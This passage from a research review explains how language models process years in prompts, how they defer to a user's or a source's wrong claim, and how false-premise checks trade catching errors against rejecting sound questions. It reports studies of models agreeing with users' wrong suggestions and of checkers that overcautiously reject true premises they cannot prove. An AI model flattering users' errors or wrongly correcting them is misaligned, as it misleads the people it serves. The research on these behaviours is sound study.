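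More recently, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examined how models process a correct year in a prompt. For example, the right continuation of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it is Juventus. The study used four models of 7 to 8 billion weights and included only facts that the models got right for at least two different years.

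To find where the year affects the answer, the researchers blocked certain tokens from attending to it and measured how far the probability of the right club fell. They found two routes. In the early and middle layers, the tokens of the name "Cristiano Ronaldo" attend to the year, and the resulting vector favours the club of that year. From the middle layers onwards, the last token of the prompt also attends to the year directly, and the small networks in the upper layers turn that signal into a preference for one club.

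They confirmed the role of the name by swapping vectors between prompts. For example, replacing the vector at "Ronaldo" in the 2010 prompt with the one from the 2020 prompt makes Juventus more likely and Real Madrid less likely, and has little effect on clubs from other years. The two routes work side by side. In three of the models, the sum of their separate effects came within 5 per cent of their joint effect. The route through the name accounted for 64 to 75 per cent of the effect for questions about political offices and 20 to 46 per cent for questions about sports teams.

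Niwa and colleagues studied only valid years, but their results suggest why a wrong year is easy to miss. In their prompts, the year selects among several facts the model has stored about one person. The Berlin Wall fell only once, so the year has nothing to select. A year that matches no stored fact may have little effect on which causes the model recalls, in which case the model would explain the fall as usual. To notice the mismatch, it must also compare the year in the question with the one it has stored.

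Word order may also matter, since tokens attend only to earlier ones. In "Why did the Berlin Wall fall in 1987?" the year comes after "Berlin Wall", so the vectors for those words can't contain it, and only the vectors from the year onwards can combine the two. Wallat and colleagues found that moving the year to the front of a question improved all six models' scores, though only by 1 to 5 per cent. Niwa and colleagues did not test other word orders, because unusual English sentences might have affected the models for other reasons.

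Kumar and Chopra found traces of deference in the models' vectors. They derived a user direction $v$ much as Lou and colleagues derived their steering direction, by comparing vectors with and without the user's wrong suggestion, and scaled it to length one. A source direction came from the notes about a verified source. They could then remove either one from a vector $h$ while the model was answering:

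$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Removing the component of $h=(3,4)$ along $v=(1,0)$ leaves $(0,4)$. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut them by 11 and 42 points, respectively. Two other models showed the same pattern, but the researchers couldn't separate the effects in a fourth. Deferring to a user and trusting a document therefore seem to be partly distinct processes, and training against one may leave the other in place.

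### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tried many ways of making the model check a question's premises before it answers. The simplest is to add an instruction to look out for false assumptions. More elaborate systems extract each presupposition from the question, check them one by one, with or without documents, and use the results to write the answer. Others fine-tune the model on questions with false premises, or switch off attention heads, as FAITH does.

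*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, August 2026) compared these methods on four benchmarks. It also measured their effect on ordinary questions with true premises, which earlier evaluations had often left out. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. Asking a model outright whether the question contained a false premise worked best on questions that did and worst on questions that didn't. Asking the question without any check worked best when the premises were true.

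How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues classified 100 questions that real users had put to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. They therefore computed an overall score from the scores on questions with false premises ($V_F$) and true ones ($V_T$):

$$V=0.13\,V_F+0.87\,V_T.$$

With these weights, a method has to gain almost seven points on questions with false premises to offset each point it loses on the others. None of the methods gained that much, and asking the plain question worked best.

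The weak part was the checking itself. To isolate it, the researchers gave models the correct list of presuppositions and asked only whether each was true. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model and evidence | Subject | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | General facts | 96 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | General facts | 92 | 74 |
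| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | General facts | 94 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all documents and reasoning | General facts | 97 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Cancer | 96 | 31 |

The high scores on false premises mean little by themselves, since a checker that rejected everything would score 100. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't prove. Reasoning made Gemini stricter in most settings, and extra documents could have the same effect.

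Suppose a product used Gemini with web search to check 1,000 questions about general facts, 130 of which had a false premise. At the rates in the table, it would catch 122 of the 130, but it would also reject the premises of 206 of the 870 sound questions. Of the 328 users it corrected, 206 would have been right.

Both the calculation and the overall score count all mistakes equally, but an unnecessary correction about a film is a nuisance, while an unchallenged false belief about a cancer treatment could be fatal. The share of false premises is also uncertain, because a sample of 100 is small, and Wang and colleagues expect the share to be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less. If it were 50 per cent, a method would need to gain only one point for each point it lost. So checking may be worthwhile in some products even with today's error rates, but using it everywhere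 would make answers worse.

Wrong dates may be easier to check than most premises. If a user says the Berlin Wall fell in 1987, the software can ask the model "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" in a fresh prompt that doesn't mention 1987, and compare the years. Unlike a yes-or-no question about 1987, this prompt doesn't encourage the model to agree with the user or to reject what it can't prove. Wallat and colleagues tried a more general version, rewording questions in several ways and using the consistency of the answers to estimate whether the original answer was right. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this beat guessing by about 15 per cent.

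This kind of check depends on how accurately the model recalls dates. It should work for the fall of the Berlin Wall, which many documents date to 1989. If a user asks why the village hall burned down in 1987, the model may produce a different year each time, or confidently give the year of another fire. The user is probably a better source on the village than the model is, so it is sensible for the model to accept the user's date.
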